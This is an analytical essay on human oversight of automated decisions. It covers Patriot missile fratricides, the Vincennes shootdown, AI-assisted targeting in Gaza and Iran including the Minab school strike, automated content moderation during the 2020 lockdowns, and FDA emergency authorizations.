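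Hawley argues from this that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. To veto a bad engagement, an operator must suspect that the system's label for the target is wrong, know how to check it and be willing to overrule it. A crew that has only practiced the drill will do none of these, so the battery will fire at the same targets whether or not anyone is at the console. The law and the manual may still describe a human in control. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, propose a stricter test, under which a firing decision is under "positive human control" only if it comes from conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical agreement with the machine.

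Hawley had a stake in being right because he had predicted trouble in 1992, but the British inquiry also listed training among the causes. The crew of the battery that spared the second F/A-18 presumably had similar training, so his rule has exceptions. By 2017 he also doubted his own remedy. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who watches a nearly autonomous system for hours and must then catch its rare mistake within seconds, and he thought it might be unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably.

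### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system tracked the airliner correctly, and the recorded data showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported a military aircraft descending toward the ship, and the captain authorized the launch. Navy investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data.

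Unlike the Patriot crews, who may have trusted a wrong label too much, the Vincennes crew gave too little weight to correct data. More human control would not have saved the airliner, because people already made the decision, but software that compared the reported descent with the recorded climb might have saved it.

Human judgment failed again in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles and shot down a US Navy jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how staff of the cruiser's carrier group saw a supposed missile displayed as a friendly track and then heard a radio call to stop shooting. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

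Whether more human control would have prevented the Patriot losses depends on the form it took. Semi-automatic mode alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, since the British inquiry describes a crew that chose to fire. A rule to wait a few more seconds, or a link to headquarters, might have. The F/A-18 is a stronger case for changing the mode. If Hawley's account is correct, requiring explicit consent would have prevented the unintended launch, though the crew might then have approved one anyway, because two other groups had also identified the aircraft as a missile.

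Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, set three conditions for meaningful control of such weapons: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. The Vincennes crew had much better information and still misread it, which fits Bode and Watts's warning that rigorous training is necessary but not sufficient. Their case studies cover only mistaken shootdowns, so they cannot show how often an operator's doubts have prevented one.

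### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. The theory of threat rigidity would predict this shift of control to fewer and more senior people. The restriction also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Similar limits were still in place in 2017, according to Hawley.

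The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the battery can engage a track. It gives commanders the control they had wanted from standby, without a "ready" order that also acts as an order to fire. The Army also added more oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and began teaching crews how to question the system's labels.

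The training reforms went less far. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school successfully demonstrated a program in which expert instructors took crews through difficult cases. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. When the Army tested new software meant to correct the failings of 2003, simulated friendly-fire losses were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". He reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

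## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

The targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used against Iran has a more limited formal role than a Patriot battery in automatic mode. It helps people find, choose and rank targets, but a person in the loop must approve each strike. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former naval intelligence officer who studies military technology calls this "decision support" and argues that such software is only as good as the organization using it. Reports from both wars suggest that people could still refuse a target but often lacked the time or information to judge it well.

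### From sensor data to an approved strike

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times, lists the people who have traditionally taken part: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each can object, but people later in the chain depend on what those earlier in it recorded.

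| Stage | What software may do | Who can refuse | What that person may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark people, vehicles or buildings in images | Imagery specialist | Anything the program did not mark |
| Identification | Combine those marks with intelligence records | Intelligence analyst | A record that is out of date |
| Selection | Suggest targets and rank them | Targeting staff | Reasons to leave a site off the list |
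| Planning | Match targets with weapons | Planner | Civilians who do not appear on the map |
| Approval | Display the assembled file | Lawyer or commander | An error that runs through the whole file |

A raid in Syria in 2019 shows how much can depend on the first stage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, describes how US special forces attacked the Islamic State leader's compound. Software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. After the software detected the vehicle, someone still had to find out who was inside.

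### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claims about AI targeting in Gaza come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published *'Lavender'* (2024) in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that a program called Lavender used surveillance data to score Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

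According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90% were correct. It then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Staff mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

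The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law and military orders.

The two accounts conflict about what officers did, but both could be right about the written rules. Officers can be ordered to examine each target independently and still not have time to do so. Abraham's sources had direct experience and agreed with each other on important points, but they were anonymous, and the 20-second figure may not describe every unit. The figure also covers only the decision to accept a person as a target. Other staff still had to choose when, where and with what weapon to attack.

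If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Confirming that a target was male would remove only the women among them. Testing a sample is a sound way to measure a system's average accuracy, but it cannot identify which names across the list are wrong. According to the officers, the army used the sample result to justify dropping the individual checks that might have caught the errors.

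Lavender is also a strong candidate for emergency delegation. The officers said that before the war the army reserved this kind of individual targeting for senior militants, and investigated each one manually and at length first. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the practice to junior members, who were far too numerous to investigate that way. If that is right, the army gave the software authority it had withheld weeks earlier.

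### Maven and Claude

The US system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Google withdrew from the project after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on the project, described the system in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war". It puts information from more than 150 sources on a shared map, which staff use to select targets and plan strikes.

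Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, is one component of Maven. Accounts differ on how much it does. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as a tool that quickly scans and summarizes documents, and adds that language models are not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Georgia Tech describes a larger role, in which Claude helps planners decide on targets and priorities. Money.bg, a Bulgarian site summarizing reports by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, says Claude recommends targets and supplies their coordinates. The risks differ by role, since a bad summary might omit an analyst's doubts, while a bad recommendation could add a site to the target list that nobody had considered attacking.

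The United States had adopted Maven well before it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. By the end of March the system had more than 25,000 accounts across the military, according to Manson, and the Pentagon planned to give it permanent funding. Maven's use against Iran therefore mostly fails the test for emergency delegation, because the military intended to rely on it anyway. The government also partly created the time pressure itself, since the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. The Patriot crews in 1991, by contrast, had to respond as fast as Iraqi missiles came in.

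### A thousand targets in 24 hours

US forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for 10 minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in a day if each worked one eight-hour shift.

| Time per target | Hours of work for 1,000 targets | People needed in 24 hours, each working 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
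| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 500 |

Twenty-one reviewers is a small number for the US military, so the tempo alone did not rule out a brief check of every target. But ten minutes may be enough only to confirm that a file is complete. To find out that a supposed barracks is now a school, a reviewer may need recent images, a second database or someone who knows the area. Requiring two people to check each file independently would double the number of reviewers needed.

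The military may also have done much of this checking before the war. Fixed sites such as bases can go on a list years in advance. According to Albergotti's sources, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinize it. Reviewers normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If much of the checking was done early, dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets would greatly understate the time people spent on each one. But a site can change after the lawyers have approved it.

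In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. He said that this time one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is at least 50 hours of work per target in 2003 and about two and a half minutes in 2026. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and he did not say how much of the old work consisted of checking. If much of it did, some of the time saved may have come from doing less of it.

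Reports also give different totals for the first month. Democracy Now! attributes a figure of 11,000 US targets to the Trump administration on day 32. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, gives 13,000 at the one-month mark in a passage about the joint US-Israeli attack, so the larger number might include Israeli strikes. But 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarizing an article in The Atlantic, attributes 13,000 to the Pentagon and dates it only to the "first weeks". The two figures may instead be from different dates. US forces had averaged about 340 targets a day, and at that rate would have gone from 11,000 to 13,000 in six more days.

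### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

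The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The main US intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility, and that record went into Maven along with those of other potential targets.

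At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials later used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which suggest that pictures taken in 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the officials' images were older, or nobody recognized what they showed.

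People had compiled the faulty record, and Albergotti's sources blamed people for the strike. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new images across thousands of sites. A simple internet search might also have caught it, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

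After Albergotti wrote in March, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg. They agreed that the data was old but added that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its faults, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

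Both accounts may be right. Maven could have worked as designed while its users took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That inference would be a form of automation bias that the laboratory experiments could not detect. People inside the command would also have had difficulty noticing the error, because Maven would have looked the same to them whether it had checked the record and found nothing wrong or had never checked it.

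After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This supports the view that AI could have helped at Minab, but does not show that the feature would have caught the error there.

The officials also blamed haste. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that having so little time to review intelligence makes mistakes inevitable.

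However, more time could have saved the school only if someone had used it to consult another source. The record had already been wrong during years when nobody was rushing. A reviewer who spent another week with the same database would have found the same military label, but a ten-minute online search might have revealed the school.

The job of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams included this kind of checking. They mapped the civilians around a target and proposed less dangerous ways to strike it. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. One person spending ten minutes on each target would need about 21 working days to look at 1,000 targets, compared with about two days for ten people. A proper civilian harm review takes longer than ten minutes, so the remaining employee could have covered only a small fraction of the list.

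The administration ended the program in 2025, months before the war, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The emergency therefore did not cause these cuts. Review by the team was routine but not mandatory, so commanders did not need to waive a rule. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing in the published evidence contradicts him or shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. But a commander who approved the site based on that file would have thought it was still a naval facility, when it no longer was.

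### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to delay releasing the findings until after the elections, but had not made a final decision on the date. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The findings were still secret when O'Connor's analysis appeared on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

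A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report on its investigation to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both the strike and another US attack the same day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. The mission's report is not legally binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike.

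The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the claims about overreliance on Maven so far come from unnamed officials who said they could share only limited information. The evidence that the record was outdated is stronger, because anyone can inspect the commercial satellite images.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One bad strike is not enough to establish whether AI targeting causes more civilian deaths than the methods it replaces. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published in November 2026, examines that question in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

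The number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. Outsiders can still compare the periods before and after December 2017, but anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain the increase.

The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an attack in Somalia on 1 April 2018 that killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. US personnel carried out the attack under looser rules that the Trump White House had approved. They had watched live video of people getting into a truck and mistook the woman and child for one man. Looser rules can increase civilian deaths by permitting more attacks or riskier ones, with or without AI.

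The Somalia findings therefore count against the hope of Maven's early supporters that AI would protect civilians, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the additional harm. A stronger study would compare deaths per strike under the same rules, ideally in places that received Maven at different times. The early algorithms were also cruder than later ones. Manson says that the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but that Microsoft at first gave up on this and trained its software to recognize only "people" and "vehicles".

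### Speed and results

O'Connor wrote in Newsweek that almost nine months after the opening attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. By July, according to an Axios report he cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein argued that US leaders had mistaken the speed and number of strikes for progress toward victory.

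The evidence in O'Connor's article is more favorable to the software than the headline, which says that AI betrayed the war. Former officials told him that the systems had largely done what their designers intended. He points out that the United States struggled to turn superior firepower into victory in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, long before Maven. AI may have made it easier to repeat the mistake of relying on firepower by supplying targets faster, but the government would not have had a better strategy if the targets had come more slowly.

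Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, a military cannot know if its tools are making things better or worse. These checks do not have to be done in the rush before a strike. At Minab, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A command that acted at once could have looked for other outdated records before the next day's strikes.

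The article also covers an error that somebody caught in time. According to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary, CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The mistake was discovered only after US forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship, and one source said it had almost started a war. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, notes that a person had written the analysis, using false claims from an AI model. Later readers may therefore have seen a human analyst's judgment with no sign that it was based on machine output. But moving forces takes time, and in this case the delay allowed a correction that would not have been possible with a missile already in flight.

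### The order to stop using Claude

The Iran war also tested whether a government can withdraw an AI system once fighting begins. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

US forces kept using Claude after the order. CentrAsia's *Ловушка ИИ* (2026) ("The AI Trap") relays a Wall Street Journal report that military commands, including Central Command, used it in the attack on Iran hours later. Central Command declined to comment. In mid-March, Georgia Tech and Albergotti still described Claude as a working part of Maven.

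Trump's announcement gave the Pentagon six months to phase the products out, so their continued use was not necessarily disobedience. According to Money.bg's summary of the American reports, the Pentagon acknowledged that it depended on the system too heavily to cut it off mid-conflict. That account is secondhand, but the phase-out period supports it, because officials would hardly have needed six months if staff could have switched to another tool or gone back to manual work overnight.

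The episode is stronger evidence that the Pentagon depended on a supplier than that people could not take back authority they had given to AI. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another company's model and leave just as much of the work to machines. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on its right to use the technology for any military task, so the dispute was not about returning decisions to people either.

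Taking back the authority itself would be harder, because people would have to take over the work the software now does. Money.bg reports that about 20 people using Maven can do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. Even if that comparison is exaggerated, a commander who switched the software off during a war would either need trained analysts the military may no longer have or have to accept far fewer strikes.

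## Content moderation by machine during the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their content reviewers home and let software make more of the moderation decisions. Both companies publish quarterly enforcement figures, so outsiders can follow the results more closely than in the military cases. YouTube wrongly removed many more videos than before, while Facebook and Instagram acted on far fewer posts about suicide and self-injury. Within months, both companies were bringing reviewers back.

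### The step YouTube dropped

YouTube normally used classifiers, programs trained to recognize likely violations, to flag videos. A human reviewer then decided whether a flagged video broke the rules. In March 2020 YouTube announced that its systems would temporarily remove some videos without this human check. A person reviewed these removals only if the video's creator appealed.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers had cleared millions of videos flagged by its software every quarter. With fewer reviewers, the company saw two options. It could remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let the software remove more by itself, knowing that some of those videos would not break its rules.

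Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, 700 of which break the rules, and reviewers have time to check 300 picked at random. If YouTube removes videos only after review, it takes down about 210 of the 700 that break the rules and leaves about 490 up. If it removes everything the software flags, it takes down all 700, along with 300 videos that break no rules.

YouTube chose to remove more content, and it accepted a particularly low level of accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it thought missing harmful content would be worst. Removals in those areas more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 videos.

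The company also tried to limit the harm to creators. It normally gives a channel a "strike" for a violation and closes the channel after three strikes within 90 days. During the emergency, it withheld strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that a video broke the rules. It kept appeals open and assigned extra resources to them.

### Half of the appeals succeeded

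The figures for the last quarter of 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). For 2020, the removal and reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the exact appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as share of appeals | Reinstated, as share of removals |
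|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 41,000 | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | 161,000 | 49.5% | 1.4% |

The 2019 row is approximate because YouTube later corrected how it counted appeals and reinstatements. The change in the spring of 2020 is still clear. Creators appealed about the same share of removals as in the previous quarter (2.9%, up from 2.7%), but their appeals succeeded twice as often.

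The success rate of appeals, about half, probably overstates the error rate for all removals, because people whose videos broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But the 161,000 reinstated videos almost certainly understate the number of mistakes, since many creators never appeal. Withholding strikes may have increased this undercount by giving creators less reason to contest a removal.

The rise in removals is weaker evidence of what the software did. Removals grew by 87% in one quarter, but WARC notes that the first quarter's total was about two million below normal. The increase was only 27% compared with the same months of 2019, for which Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives a total of 8,988,500.

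According to Input, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that more than half of the removed videos had no views and more than 80% had fewer than ten. Fast removal helps when a video is harmful, but it also means that an innocent video can reach no one unless an appeal succeeds.

### Suicide and self-injury posts on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook also sent its contract reviewers home in mid-March. In a press call on 18 March, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company was moving its most sensitive work to full-time employees (Facebook, 2020). He wanted more people than usual working on suicide and self-injury, because he feared that isolation would harm people's mental health. He expected enforcement to suffer mainly in less urgent categories.

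Enforcement against suicide and self-injury content fell sharply. The table shows how many such posts Facebook and Instagram acted on. The figures up to June 2020 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and the later ones from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021).

| Quarter | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2019 | 2.5 million | 845,900 |
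| October–December 2019 | 5.0 million | 896,800 |
| January–March 2020 | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| April–June 2020 | 911,000 | 275,000 |
| July–September 2020 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| October–December 2020 | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |

Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president in charge of enforcement, blamed the shortage of reviewers. In Facebook's August *Press Call Transcript* (2020), he explained that people could not easily review graphic material at home with their families around. Reviewers' decisions also helped the software find identical and similar posts. If one decision normally leads the software to 20 copies, 100 missing decisions could leave 2,000 copies online. Rosen said the remaining reviewers had concentrated on the most harmful material, such as live videos.

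The table probably exaggerates the effect of the lockdown. On Facebook, the largest drop came between the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were in their offices for most of the latter quarter. A labeling error also caused some of the apparent decline. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports in *Corrections and adjustments* that it had recorded some suicide and self-injury posts as graphic violence. It found the mistake after regaining some manual review capacity in September 2020 but does not give the number of posts.

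A fall in removals also does not show how many harmful posts people saw. Facebook estimated that such posts made up less than 0.05% of views, but their share could have risen from, say, 0.01% to 0.03% and still been below that limit.

### Why the errors differed by category

Facebook's enforcement fell in some categories but rose in others. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company acted on 22.5 million hate speech posts from April to June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. Action on terrorist content rose from 6.3 million posts to 8.7 million. He credited the hate speech increase mainly to better detection in several languages, including improvements that Facebook had made before April. When a French journalist asked whether people stuck at home had posted more hate speech, Rosen again pointed to automation. Outsiders could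 not check this explanation because Facebook had not yet published an estimate of how much hate speech its users saw.

Facebook removed more of what its software could recognize and less of what depended on human review, and Zuckerberg had planned to put more effort into suicide prevention. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, therefore oversimplified when it contrasted YouTube's decision to remove too much with an apparent decision by Facebook to remove too little.

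A better explanation is what each company did with a post when nobody was available to judge it. Where YouTube had set its software to remove suspicious videos, the shortage of reviewers led to more wrongful removals. On Facebook, the shortage left more harmful posts online where the company needed a person to make or extend a decision. The same emergency could therefore cause both kinds of error, even within one company.

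### Appeals without review

Facebook could not always offer appeals during the lockdowns. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* reports that almost nobody could appeal from April to June 2020. The company instead let users register that they disagreed with a removal. Staff studied these complaints in aggregate and restored some posts.

Studying complaints in aggregate can reveal a faulty rule, but it does little to help someone whose post the software has misclassified in an unusual way. In the same quarter, Facebook also stopped estimating how often users saw graphic violence and adult nudity. It lost two sources of information about its errors while it was relying more on software.

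The change to appeals outlasted the lockdowns. Until early 2022, Meta left users' disagreements with its moderation decisions out of its appeal figures because it did not guarantee that it would review them. It has since said that it reviews many of them and includes those in the figures. A low number of appeals at Facebook in 2020 is therefore not evidence that its software was accurate.

### The reviewers' return

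By August 2020, most of Facebook's reviewers were working again, mainly from home. The company had started to bring a small number back to offices to review the most graphic material. According to Adweek, contract workers could choose whether to return. In November, Facebook told NPR that most of its more than 15,000 reviewers were still working from home (Michigan Public, 2020).

Enforcement recovered as the reviewers returned. Facebook attributed the increases in action on suicide and self-injury content at the end of 2020 to "increased reviewer capacity". But returning reviewers may not explain the whole recovery since the summer, because in the third quarter Facebook also began removing more kinds of graphic self-injury content.

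YouTube brought back more reviewers in September. Tubefilter (2020) reports that Mohan linked the decision to the record number of removals and acknowledged that machines were less precise than people.

The high rate of successful appeals did not last. Google (2022), YouTube's owner, reported that from July to September 2022 YouTube removed 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos. About 11% of appeals succeeded, well below the rate before the pandemic. Creators were also appealing a larger share of removals, so the average appeal may have been weaker. Reinstatements were about 0.5% of removals, within the range of the two quarters before the lockdowns. In the quarter shown in Google's *Transparency Report* in March 2025, 15% of appeals succeeded.

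In guidance available in April 2026, YouTube again described human review of flagged videos, in which trained reviewers decide whether a video breaks the rules and record the reason. If the creator appeals, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers the appeal. The guidance does not establish that a person checks every video before removal.

In an explanation dated November 2024 and still online in May 2026, Meta says that its technology detects and removes most content that breaks its rules before anyone reports it. People review less clear cases, such as posts with complex language or images that depend on context. The explanation may not reflect later changes.

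### The emergency and the longer trend

YouTube had automated most detection long before the pandemic. Its original figures for the last quarter of 2017, which mistakenly included some copyright cases, show that software first flagged about 81% of the videos YouTube removed. The emergency changed who made the final decision. This is a clear case of emergency delegation because YouTube described human assessment as its normal practice and the change as temporary.

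Facebook's case is less clear. Rosen said that the company had "expedited some work which was already underway" to reorganize enforcement. *How We Review Content* (Facebook, 2020) describes the new arrangement, in which software decides some cases where a violation is highly likely and puts the most harmful posts at the front of the reviewers' queue, which had previously been chronological. In November, Facebook (2020) said it was using automated systems first to review more content across all types of violation. The company would probably have made many of these changes later anyway.

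Using software to rank posts for review does not necessarily weaken human oversight. When reviewers are scarce, sending them the most dangerous posts first can save lives, provided the software identifies them correctly. Oversight weakens more when no person ever reviews the low-ranked posts.

Facebook warned in March 2020 that nobody would review some of the posts users reported. Three years later it was still not fully reviewing every reported post, and civil rights groups and regulators were calling the practice dangerous, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). This looks like a ratchet effect, but Facebook's pre-pandemic plans and its secrecy make it hard to say how much of it the pandemic caused. When a reporter asked in August 2020 how far human review had fallen, Rosen had no exact figure, and the digital rights group EFF criticized Facebook for not explaining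 how its automated tools and reviewers worked together.

### Why the companies gave decisions back to people

The most important reason was probably that Facebook had kept its reviewers. Axios' *Facebook will indefinitely pay contractors it has sent home* (2020) reports that Zuckerberg promised to keep paying contractors in full, even if they could not work from home, and set no end date. Facebook therefore did not have to recruit and train a new workforce to restore human review.

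The companies also needed human reviewers to keep the software working. Zuckerberg warned in March that the training of the AI systems would degrade over time without them, and YouTube relied on reviewers' decisions to improve its classifiers. Even a company that cared little about individual mistakes therefore had a reason to bring reviewers back.

Visible errors added to the pressure to bring human reviewers back, especially at YouTube. Creators noticed when their videos disappeared, and the company could use their appeals to measure how often it had been wrong. But Facebook brought reviewers back even though it had largely suspended appeals, so appeals cannot have been essential. Facebook had other evidence, including a fall in the number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on.

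The announcement that the change was temporary probably mattered less. YouTube's promise gave creators a standard to hold it to, but it set no deadline, and nothing would have forced the company to keep it. The original problem was also temporary, because the companies had lost access to their offices rather than decided that human reviewers were unnecessary. Reviewers could return as they found safe ways to work.

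Facebook faced fewer of these pressures to have people review user reports. Someone who reports a harmful post may never learn whether a person looked at it, and an unanswered report is not counted as a wrongful removal. Reviewing every report would also cost Facebook money long after its offices reopened.

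## Emergency authorization of tests and medical software during COVID-19

In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally reviews medical products before they go on sale, let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review. Many of the tests worked badly, and the agency tightened the policy seven weeks later. Unlike YouTube, which had stopped checking individual decisions, the FDA had stopped checking the tests themselves.

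### Two ways to relax the rules

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is US permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product for a new purpose, in a declared emergency. It requires a lower level of evidence than normal approval, as the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) acknowledges. To get a drug approved, a company must supply substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. For an EUA, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021) requires only that it be reasonable to believe, given all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective". The FDA must also conclude that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available.

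Most tests and medical software count as devices, and many don't have to meet the drug standard even in normal times. A maker can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The normal process is still slow. *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, an article by FDA officials, puts a typical manufacturer's submission for full approval of a test at about 2,000 pages, compared with 100 to 200 for a COVID-19 emergency use authorization (EUA).

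The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) only after the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) declares that circumstances justify it. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, HHS made four of these declarations in February and March 2020, covering diagnostic tests, respirators, other medical devices, and drugs and vaccines. An EUA lasts until the Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the EUA. The FDA may revise or revoke it if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health requires it. After a year, the maker must receive a written explanation of the obstacles to normal approval. But the law has no sunset clause, which would end the power on a set date unless it was renewed.

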